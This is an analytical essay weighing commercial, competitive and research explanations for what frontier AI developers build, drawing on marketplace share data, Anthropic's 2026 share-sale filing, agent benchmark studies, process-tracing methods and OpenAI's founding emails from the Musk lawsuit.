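Here $\theta$ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, $s$ is the version's current share, and $g$ is how much rivals' capability grows in a year. The estimates for the whole marketplace are $\theta = 2.74$, $s = 0.016$ and $g = 1.03$, which give a rate of 2.78. At that rate, a version keeps $e^{-2.78}$, or about 6%, of its share after a year, close to what Zhang and colleagues observed. The formula is right on average across twelve kinds of use, but it wrongly predicts a decline in translation.

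Zhang and colleagues also calculate how market shares would change in a simplified market where three equal developers start with 27% each. A developer that stopped releasing models would lose share at a rate that would leave it with about an eighth of its original share after a year. One that moved ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability, or about three and a half months of frontier progress, would rise to 46%, while one that fell behind by the same amount would drop to 14%.

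If these figures are roughly right, a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money, at least among buyers who can switch easily. A developer that hurries to match a rival may just be protecting its sales, so the hurry alone is poor evidence that it wants to be first for any other reason.

The marketplace also gives developers a commercial reason to keep improving at programming in particular, because customers leave old programming models but keep using old translation models. A new programming model earns money for only about a third as long as a role-play model, but programming had about five times as much traffic, which more than makes up for the shorter time.

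### How far the marketplace data reach

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, and developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues think old versions lose users at least as fast in those products, because the developer usually makes the new model the default on launch day.

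A version's share can also fall much faster than its income. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly, and at their growth rates the drop would have been 67% to 78%.

The data are weaker evidence on whether developers respond to each other's releases. Anthropic had the highest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, and its eight frontier versions arrived a median of one week after a rival's. Other developers released 22 frontier versions in the same period, about one every five weeks, so dates chosen at random would have given a median gap of three to four weeks. The shorter gap suggests a reaction, but with only eight releases it could be luck. Even if the timing was deliberate,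 a week is too short to change much besides the release date.

More generally, it is hard to infer causes from dates on this marketplace, because comparable models arrive so often that almost everything happens shortly after one. An older version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without such a release. Zhang and colleagues therefore base the four-fifths estimate on which versions gained share, not on what happened after each launch.

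### Money also pays for the race

Even a developer that wanted only to build AGI first would need a great deal of money. A frontier training run costs between $100 million and $1 billion, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that to repay its own run, a model version would have to reach sales at an annual rate of about three times that cost within a month of launch. The final run is also a small part of the spending. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $4.1 billion, in each case more than ten times the estimated cost of the final runs for that year's models.

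A developer that cared only about winning the capability race would still sell programming agents to businesses, reduce the cost of inference and close products that lost money. The commercial explanation predicts the same behavior, so sales figures and total spending can't show whether the goal is money or the race. Cases where a developer has to give up some of one to get more of the other are more useful evidence.

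### Explanations that can both be true

Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that political scientists' usual methods for comparing explanations give clear guidance only when the explanations exclude each other. Zaks calls such explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. Zaks reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and found that the same evidence led to different and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the analysis allowed for other relationships between the rival explanations.

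Expected revenue and racing can both influence what developers build, though the stronger claim that only expected revenue decides it would rule out racing. Evidence for one influence isn't automatically evidence against the other. For example, an internal forecast of large sales from a programming agent supports the claim that revenue matters, but it doesn't make it any less likely that the company also feared being overtaken.

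It helps to ask how one change would have affected one decision. For example, would a developer still have funded its automated research team if it had expected no sales or savings from the team's work? The answer is either yes or no, so evidence for one counts against the other.

### Why there may be no percentage

Sometimes there is no single answer to how much of a decision is due to profit and how much to racing. For example, a developer might give 10 units of computing power to automated AI research out of curiosity alone. Interest from customers would double that amount, and a close rival would triple it.

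| Motives besides curiosity | Units of computing power |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Customers | 20 |
| A close rival | 30 |
| Both | 60 |

Together the two motives add 50 units. Take away the customers first and the total falls from 60 to 30, so customers seem to account for 60% of the increase and the rival for 40%. Take away the rival first and the total falls from 60 to 20, so the rival seems to account for 80% and customers for only 20%. Both calculations are correct. (Gan's estimate of how much the contest adds to the danger of AI depended on the order of removal for the same reason.)

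If customers had added 20 units and the rival 30, the shares would be 40% and 60% in either order. The shares depend on the order when causes strengthen each other, as the loop between revenue and research suggests these two do. A project might even need both motives to get approval. Removing either would then cancel the whole project, so 100% of it could be attributed to each.

Percentages can also depend on the model used to estimate them. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the same sales data on the assumption that buyers see one developer's versions as closer substitutes for each other than for a rival's. Rivals then accounted for 79% of the lost share, but the part that went to the developer's own newer versions rose to 36%. These add up to more than 100% because, by the model's estimate, the old version also became somewhat more appealing, which offset part of the loss.

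A better question is what would have happened without the rival, because it has a definite answer even when causes interact. In the invented example, the developer would have used 20 units without the rival instead of 60.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations disagree most clearly about decisions in which revenue, racing and available methods point in different directions.

| Question | Commercial explanation | Race explanation | Research explanation |
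|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers fund a capability that nobody will pay for? | Only if it cuts costs, improves other products or attracts investment | Yes, if it brings AGI closer or being first at it is valuable in itself | Yes, if existing methods make it the natural next step |
| Do they drop a profitable capability that doesn't help in the race? | Only if they expect the same resources to earn more elsewhere | Yes, when chips or staff are scarce, unless its profits pay for more research than it displaces | Not while the methods behind it are still improving |
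| Do plans change after a rival's advance that takes no customers? | Little, unless they expect to lose sales or investment later | Yes, especially if the rival is close | Yes, if the advance shows that a method works, whoever made it |
| Do developers without customers or investors build the same things? | No, unless their funders happen to want the same things | Yes, if they are trying to win the same race | Yes, if they have similar methods, chips and staff |

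Each prediction depends on a condition, and most arguments about real cases will be about whether that condition holds. Suppose a company closes a video product that earns $200 million a year. If it could earn $300 million by using the same chips to serve programmers, closing the product makes commercial sense. If it instead gives the chips to an internal research project that it expects to save $50 million, the decision counts against the commercial explanation. Outsiders who know only that the product closed can't tell these cases apart. They also need to know what replaced it and what the company expected each option to earn before it chose.

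Even a large, lasting and secret project without buyers could reflect either racing or research. Racing is the more likely explanation if the developer picks unprofitable capabilities that speed up its own AI research, rather than any subject that suits its methods.

A rival can make an advance without taking any customers, for example by demonstrating a model that can run AI experiments by itself but not selling it. If a developer doubles its own team a month later, it isn't replacing lost sales, because nobody can switch to the rival's model. The researcher still needs a record of the developer's plans from before the demonstration, because rivals release models so often. On OpenRouter, a leading model faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks, so nearly any change of plan will follow some rival's announcement.

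Comparisons between developers with different funding resemble experiments, but they are easy to misread, as research on Soviet weapons illustrates. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* (1984), a review of three books, found that several explanations could each account for the Soviet Union's deployment of the SS-20, a medium-range nuclear missile. It concluded that the causes of Soviet weapons decisions were generally the opposite of those in the United States. Two very different systems can therefore build the same kind of thing for different reasons. If a developer without paying customers also works on programming, that shows only that customers aren't necessary for the choice, and they may still drive it at other developers.

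The four questions don't help much with programming, because every explanation predicts it. The details of a programming agent may be more revealing. Wang (2026), writing about how to identify causes within a single case, argues that different causes of the same general outcome typically give it different features. A programming agent built for business customers should be good at maintaining old company software and should keep records that auditors can check. One built mainly to speed up AI research should be best at running experiments and making training faster, and the developer might use it for months before selling it.

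### A precedent: why governments buy weapons

The political scientist James Kurth faced a similar problem in explaining American weapons purchases. In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), he compared two accounts of how the government chose which aircraft, missiles and space systems to buy. Under the "official imperative", the military decides what it needs, companies compete, and the most cost-effective design wins. Under the "follow-on imperative", when a factory is about to run out of work, the government gives it a new contract, usually for something similar to its last product.

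Kurth listed 17 major contracts awarded between 1960 and 1977, and the follow-on imperative fitted 15 of them. The official account could also explain most of the same contracts, because a company that has just built a military transport plane knows how to build the next one and may well submit the best design.

Kurth's better evidence was three cases in which senior officials overruled the government's technical board and gave the contract to a different company. The board recommended Boeing for both the F-111 fighter-bomber and the C-5A transport plane, but the contracts went to General Dynamics and Lockheed, respectively. It recommended Martin for the Apollo moon programme, but North American got the work. The board's technical recommendations therefore can't explain who won these contracts.

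Even these cases don't prove that officials were trying to keep factories open. Kurth pointed out that many of the factories were in California, Texas and New York, which matter in presidential elections, so officials may have been thinking of votes. Jacques Gansler of the Analytic Sciences Corporation, who testified the same day, suggested instead that a company short of work puts its best people on the next bid and offers a very attractive price. He also said the Pentagon had recently refused to give a helicopter contract to the company that badly needed it. Kurth accepted that Gansler could be right about some contracts. He also accepted that the Trident missile fitted the follow-on pattern but had a good military justification too.

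Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, tested strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations and concluded that none was enough by itself. His economic explanation did poorly on MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can hit separate targets. Yet two of those missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, are among the 15 contracts that fit the follow-on pattern. The need for work could explain why Boeing and Lockheed received new missile contracts when they did, but not why the new missiles carried several warheads. An explanation of AI development could likewise predict who builds the next model and when, but not what the model is trained to do.

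### What a single document can prove

Political scientists call this kind of detailed work process tracing, which means testing explanations of a single case against evidence of how people reached the decision. Collier (2011) stresses in *Understanding Process Tracing* that it starts with careful description. Before explaining why a developer moved staff to a new project, a researcher has to establish how many people worked on it on particular dates.

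Collier sets out four tests from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. They differ in whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

Suppose a developer has moved a fifth of its research compute to automated AI research. One explanation is that it did so only because it feared a rival, and the other is that it would have done so anyway. The documents and percentages below are invented, and the example assumes that a researcher can read all of the company's files.

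| Test | Necessary or sufficient? | Document | Chance of finding it if fear was decisive / if it wasn't | Odds multiply by, if found | Odds multiply by, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Neither | A staff newsletter describing the rival's progress | 60% / 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Necessary | Minutes showing that executives knew of the rival's progress before they decided | 98% / 50% | 2 | 0.04 |
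| Smoking gun | Sufficient | A private memo from the chief executive: the savings don't justify this, but we can't let them get there first | 20% / 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | Both | A confidential form, required for every large transfer, on which executives name the rival as the deciding reason | 95% / 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

The amount by which finding a document multiplies an explanation's odds is the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule. The minutes are a hoop test because their absence almost rules out fear of the rival, since people can't react to something they haven't heard of. Finding them only doubles the odds of that explanation. Finding the chief executive's memo, the smoking-gun test, would be strong evidence, but its absence means little because most executives would never write such a thing down.

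A more typical result is less conclusive. A researcher who starts with even odds and finds the newsletter and the minutes but not the memo ends up at about 2.4 to 1, or a 71% chance that fear of the rival was decisive. This assumes that the three findings are independent.

Failing to find a document is also much weaker evidence when the researcher has only some of the files. If the researcher has a random tenth of them, failing to find the minutes multiplies the odds by 0.95 instead of 0.04. Outsiders usually have far less than a tenth of an AI company's internal documents, so they can rarely reject an explanation just because they haven't found a record it predicts.

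Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly. Few tests are perfectly necessary or sufficient, and the same document can fall into different categories depending on what the researcher already knows. If this chief executive was famous for blaming every expensive project on competitors, the private memo might be closer to a straw in the wind. In Collier's table, passing a test also weakens the rival explanations. That is correct here because the two explanations exclude each other, but the memo would do little to weaken the claim that expected savings *also* mattered.

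### How good evidence goes wrong

Public statements are the easiest evidence to find and often the least useful. An executive who wants lighter regulation has a reason to tell lawmakers that the country is in a race, regardless of what drives the company's spending. If 80% of executives who fear a rival would make that claim, and 70% of those who don't would make it too, the claim has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests, such as when a company tells investors that a large project probably won't pay for itself.

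Selecting cases that fit can make a weak explanation look strong. If seven of 20 big decisions by AI developers fit only the race explanation, seven fit only the commercial one and six fit both, supporters of either could write a convincing article about the 13 decisions that fit their view. Kurth guarded against this by listing every major contract in his period, including the two that didn't fit. His three cases of officials overruling the board's recommendation are weaker evidence, because the board's advice in most other cases was secret. If reporters mainly hear about the board's advice when officials ignore it, those three cases make overruling look more common than it was.

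A milder version of the same bias comes from testing a favourite explanation first. The *Process tracing briefing* from TASO, a British organisation that evaluates education programmes, repeats advice from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel to be equally tough on every explanation. They warn against starting with one and using the others only for facts it can't explain. Someone who starts with profit and considers racing only when profit fails will attribute to profit every decision that both explain.

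Separate events can also be parts of a single decision. Kurth's 15 matching contracts came from only nine production lines, and three of the contracts went to Lockheed's factory in Georgia. If officials had decided once to keep that factory open, the three contracts would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Similarly, a developer that closes a video product may end a partnership with a film studio, free thousands of chips and reassign a hundred engineers. The end of the partnership adds almost no evidence, because it had to follow from the closure. The reassignment is new evidence only if the company had a choice about where to send the engineers, for example between a product that was selling well and an internal research project with no customers.

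## What developers spend on and aim at

A developer can't run the same chip on two projects at once, so its spending is usually better evidence of its priorities than its speeches are. But developers publish little about their spending, and most available figures cover whole companies rather than particular capabilities.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing budgets

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion includes $3 billion for training and $2 billion for other research. Press reports gave $1 billion for other research, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. The estimates rely on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which include a forecast for the last three months of the year. The documents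 probably also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of its released models, or 9.6% of its spending on research compute. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. GPT-4.5, a general-purpose model, probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Its run cost about $346 million if it used 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, all of which are within Epoch AI's ranges.

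By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its computing power about evenly between research and inference. Anthropic's newer figures look more like OpenAI's from 2024. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. By the company's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

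### Why a large research budget settles little

Anthropic spends more on research than on serving its customers. A race to AGI would explain this, but so would commercial pressure, because customers on the OpenRouter marketplace leave older models quickly and a developer needs new ones to keep them. The research explanation also predicts heavy spending, because according to scaling laws, larger training runs produce better models.

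A breakdown of research spending by capability would be much more useful. Suppose a developer's research budget rises from $6 billion to $9 billion after a good year for sales. The commercial explanation predicts that most of the extra money will go wherever customers' spending is growing or costs are easiest to cut. The race explanation predicts that automated AI research will get the largest share. The research explanation predicts that the money will go to whichever methods improved most that year.

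Even the developer's own accountants would struggle to break down spending by field. A developer first trains one general model on all kinds of text, and nobody can sensibly assign the cost of that stage to programming or to law. Later training, purchases of training tasks and researchers' time are easier to assign. Programming would also need two lines in the accounts, one for the kind of software that customers write and one for the developer's own experiments.

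Outsiders have even less information. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo used between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and that the general model GPT-4o used between $10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$. The video model could therefore have used anywhere from a fiftieth as much computing as GPT-4o to ten times as much. Denain and Wu have a narrower estimate for a video model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, but they considered it reasonable partly because video brought in a third of the company's revenue. Using that estimate as evidence that spending follows revenue would be circular.

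Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how developers allocate computing power, in order to show how fast AI is developing. Knowing how much goes to research and how much to serving customers might be enough for that purpose, but not for testing explanations of the direction of AI development.

### What Anthropic told investors

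On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share sale. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company that misstates or omits something important in a prospectus, so the financial figures deserve more trust than a speech or a blog post. The law does less to make a company's warnings informative, because listing an unlikely risk is safer than leaving out a real one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. Anthropic filed its third revision, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November. A specific warning added later is better evidence than a standard one.

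Anthropic's revenue overtook its computing costs in 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company took in about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts computing costs at 58% of revenue in the third quarter, which lowers the ratio to about $1.72 for each dollar.

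Anthropic also returned to an operating loss that quarter, losing $567 million on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

Anthropic signed contracts to rent more chips at a premium, although most of its computing had gone to research in the first half of the year. It could probably have moved some of the research chips to customers instead, so it seems to have thought the research was worth at least the premium price. But a company that expected large sales from its next model would make the same choice as one trying to build AGI first.

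The third-quarter accounts give clearer support for the commercial explanation when it comes to cheaper models. Nolan reports that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Models that cost less to run would help protect the company's margins.

Anthropic's spending commitments add to this pressure. As of the amended filing, it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully examined $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the original filing and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. Dina quotes the consequence: "Paying for it requires revenue from end customers." So even if Anthropic signed these contracts to win a race, it now has to sell a great deal to pay for them.

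### What the filing says about rivals

The filing's warnings about rivals partly concern access to chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first and might learn enough about Anthropic's needs to shape their competitive strategies. Anthropic is therefore setting up data centres with other partners. It has also agreed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 with SpaceX, which owns another competitor, xAI.

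These warnings show that Anthropic worries about its rivals, but not what it fears losing. A prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares, so it would describe a rival mainly as a threat to the business even if the founders cared more about who builds AGI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the filing makes Anthropic look more commercial than it is.

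Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors therefore have more freedom to give up profit than those of an ordinary company, but the legal form doesn't show whether they use it.

### Automated AI research as a target

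Automated AI research is valuable to a developer mainly because it leads to better models. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's filing presents this as both an opportunity and a danger. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes two warnings that Anthropic added in the amendment of 2 November. The first was that the company had been slow to notice some large increases in the speed of its own research. The second was that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its safety policy treats as a threshold. Anthropic based the second warning on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold.

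Both warnings are unusually specific, and in the first, Anthropic admits a failure of monitoring. But the company also tells investors in both that its technology is improving very fast, so the warnings don't clearly go against its interests. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics could dismiss them as promotion.

The commercial and race explanations value automated AI research differently. If it cuts the time needed to develop a model from 12 months to nine, releasing the model three months early could bring in a lot of sales, which is enough to explain the investment commercially. If each new model also cuts the development time of the next by a quarter, the second model takes 6.75 months, the third 5.1 and the fourth 3.8, so the developer finishes four models in about 25 months instead of 48.

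As development speeds up, a rival that stays three months behind starts out a third of a model behind but is about four fifths of a model behind by the fourth model. The race explanation emphasizes this growing lead. But the speed-up might not continue. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, on the "data and compute bottlenecks" that stand in the way.

Developers could have reason to build AI research agents even if they expected neither sales nor a growing lead from them. They already have programming agents, and a computer can score many machine-learning tasks. Their own researchers can also judge an AI research agent's work, whereas they would have to hire lawyers to judge a legal agent's.

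All three explanations therefore predict at least some investment in automated AI research. Other developers' announcements don't help much in choosing between them. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has said it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement, and that the Japanese company Sakana AI has opened a laboratory devoted to it. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls Anthropic's pursuit a race, but a company that was only trying to improve its products might look much the same to outsiders. It would be more informative to know how much computing power Anthropic uses to train models specifically for AI research, and what it expects to gain.

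### How much research AI already does

Developers' own measures give very different impressions of AI's role in their work, depending on what is counted. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a second-quarter analyst's note, puts the share of production code that Anthropic merges through Claude at more than 80%. But in September Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led only 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

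The last measure is the most relevant because research involves choosing the question, designing the experiment and interpreting the result as well as writing code. Anthropic based it on its own models' ratings, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well those models can distinguish leading a project from assisting with it.

The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI, noticed that AI spending per researcher had risen sharply in late July, apparently at OpenAI. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending shows how much researchers use AI, but not how much useful research it does for them.

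These figures all measure the use of AI in research, not whether a company decided to train AI for research. A company that builds a good programming agent for its customers will naturally give it to its own engineers. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore shows that AI research at Anthropic is becoming automated, but only suggests that the company has been aiming for this.

### Benchmarks and the labour market

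Benchmarks are public, so outsiders can study them much more easily than budgets. Wang and colleagues studied 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. A few are very large, so the team sampled tasks in batches of five until new batches added hardly any new kinds of work. This reduced one set of 20,020 tasks to 860, and the whole collection to 10,288. A language model then matched the tasks to a catalogue of 1,016 occupations. When two people checked 90 of its matches, they and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

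The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics. Architecture and engineering account for only 0.7% of the examples, although 71% of the work in those fields is digital. The benchmarks also concentrate on two narrow skills, getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment. They largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

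Wang and colleagues argue that convenience drives benchmarking, noting that benchmarks include few tasks from either management, which pays well, or personal care, which pays poorly. Convenience explains the neglect of management especially well, because managers' goals are often ambiguous and the results of their decisions may take years to appear.

### Does convenience explain the programming focus?

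Benchmark counts are a poor measure of what developers spend, partly because of how Wang's team chose the tasks. The team took about 300 tasks each from most of the large benchmarks, so a benchmark that every developer uses can count the same as one that developers ignore. It also included only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment. A benchmark that only asks a model to draft a contract might not qualify, which could make legal work look more neglected than it is.

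University researchers can rarely afford to hire dozens of lawyers as graders, so convenience also matters more to them than to developers. Benchmarks that developers wrote are therefore better evidence of what developers want. OpenAI's staff wrote at least three of the 43. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs that people had paid for, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and GDPval of tasks from paid work in many occupations. Two of these are still about computing, but the three together seem to reflect an interest in paid work and AI research as well as in tests that are easy to run.

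The most serious objection to Wang's conclusion is that customers of AI models spend their money on programming. Wang and colleagues measure economic value by the wages employers pay people, but a developer cares about what those employers would pay for a model. By that measure, a focus on programming doesn't neglect economic value. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and the company's office agent, Cowork, and PitchBook calls Anthropic's dependence on business spending on programming a risk.

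But customers may spend on programming because developers had already made their models good at it. The order of events partly supports this. Academics published SWE-bench, the best-known test of fixing real software bugs, in October 2023. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, compared with $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Large sales of programming agents can't have prompted the benchmark, though there were already signs of demand, as Microsoft's GitHub had been selling a simpler programming assistant since 2022. Developers probably focused on programming first largely because it was convenient, and still invest so much in it largely because customers spend money on it.

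Programming also has wider uses than an occupational count suggests because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people can use software for tasks in many other fields. An agent that writes a program to check a company's accounts is doing some of an accountant's work. Developers might therefore treat programming as a route to automating office work, although general programming tests miss much of what is particular to law or management.

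### Benchmarks of paid work

Some newer benchmarks use paid work as their starting point, even when a computer can't check the results. GDPval takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public cover 48% of Wang's categories of work, while SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks cover 13%.

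Commercial interest can explain why OpenAI chose such an expensive method for its benchmark, while convenience can't. Employers want to know whether a model can do their employees' work. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a company racing to build AGI would want nearly the same benchmark.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and architecture. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

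This progress is some evidence against a strict version of the research explanation, under which improvement should be much slower on work that can't be checked automatically. Developers may have found other ways to train models on such projects, or skills from programming may have carried over. The scores alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, so they are also weak evidence that developers moved resources into this kind of work.

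Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the index, so its existence is weak evidence of what the frontier developers want. Anthropic's decision to publish its own result is better evidence that the company cares about paid work outside programming. That evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had committed to publishing the score before it knew that its model was ahead.

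## Decisions to launch, fund and cancel

Spending figures show only what a developer bought, but emails, testimony and leaked instructions sometimes show what else it considered and why executives rejected the other options. At least some evidence of this kind exists for four of OpenAI's decisions: to change from a non-profit to a profit-seeking company, to launch ChatGPT, to close the video app Sora, and to work on famous mathematical problems.

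### Why OpenAI stopped relying on donations

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019 it announced a subsidiary that could pay investors a return. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, sued over the change. The case made public an unusually good record of how the founders reached that decision, including private emails, a personal journal and three weeks of testimony. The founders could have wanted money for its own sake or to keep up with Google.

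Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, worried about Google from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message that Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent to Musk in May 2015. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." OpenAI had no customers at the time, so these emails are good evidence of a rivalry that wasn't about sales.

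The founders saw a need for billions of dollars only later, when they came to think that research depended more on computing power. In February 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive cluster had to be 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, and wrote that the hardware for AGI would probably cost less than $10 billion.

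Donations would not have covered the full $10 billion. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable income at about $133.2 million for 2016 to 2020, or roughly $27 million a year. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 375 years.

The emails also help check what people remembered in court. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever traced the discussion of a for-profit company to OpenAI's 2017 victory over a top player of the video game Dota 2. But his own update of 20 July, which predicted that OpenAI's program would beat all humans within a month, already listed designing the for-profit structure as a coming task, so the victory didn't give the founders the idea, though it may have made them more confident.

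### The offers OpenAI's founders refused

To get the money, the founders also considered looking for more donations, selling a new digital currency, merging with the chip company Cerebras, joining Musk's car company Tesla, or setting up a for-profit company under Musk's control. In November 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, ranked three options in his journal. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives the order as a for-profit company with suitable controls, then a well-funded non-profit, then leaving to start something new.

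The best evidence that money was the aim also comes from Brockman, who asked himself in the journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that he told the jury he had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or break with him, and that with a billion dollars he would have been content either way. His stake is now worth almost $30 billion, but its size isn't evidence of the aim in 2017, because nobody knew then what OpenAI would be worth.

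In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman also wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. This admission is more credible than anything they said at trial, because they made it privately, to their own discredit, years before the lawsuit. But they were explaining why they hadn't objected sooner to Musk having so much control, not why OpenAI needed investors.

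In the same email they offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire if Musk would work with them. They refused only to let one person have absolute control of AGI, and pointed out that Musk feared such a "dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They later turned down Tesla too, even though Andrej Karpathy, who worked for Musk there, had argued that its revenue was the most promising way to match Google's resources. Founders who cared only about beating Google would have had good reason to accept. The refusals make more sense if they wanted to be first and also cared who would control AGI, although they were protecting their own positions as well.

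In November 2017, OpenAI was a few months away from a shortage of money. Brockman wrote in his journal that month that more dollars wouldn't make it move faster just then, but he also estimated that it could need up to $150 million in 2018, more than donors gave in five years.

In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough cash for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied nine days later that OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was zero, and that it needed "billions per year immediately." The new company's purpose was therefore to let OpenAI spend on a scale that donors wouldn't support, rather than to rescue it from a cash shortage.

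OpenAI (2019) gave much the same reason when it announced the company, and said it would concentrate on technology and "not commercial products." It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so the cap isn't much evidence of restraint. A year earlier, Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times. In October 2019, Fortune (2019) quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had raised.

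### How far the lawsuit settles it

The verdict doesn't help answer this question. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the advisory jury decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge agreed. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he would appeal, and stressed that the jury had made no finding on whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

Lawyers for each side chose exhibits that helped them, OpenAI published others, and the archive has many redactions, so the documents are not a random sample. One of the most quoted passages is Brockman's note that it would be "a lie" to promise loyalty to the non-profit and convert it three months later. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited the note in sending the case to trial. The note is relevant to whether the founders were honest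 with Musk, but it is weak evidence of why they wanted the structure.

Altman testified that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable investors, far short of the hundreds of millions or billions that, according to The Mendocino Voice, they needed. He had a strong incentive to say this, but the tax filings and the 2017 emails support his account.

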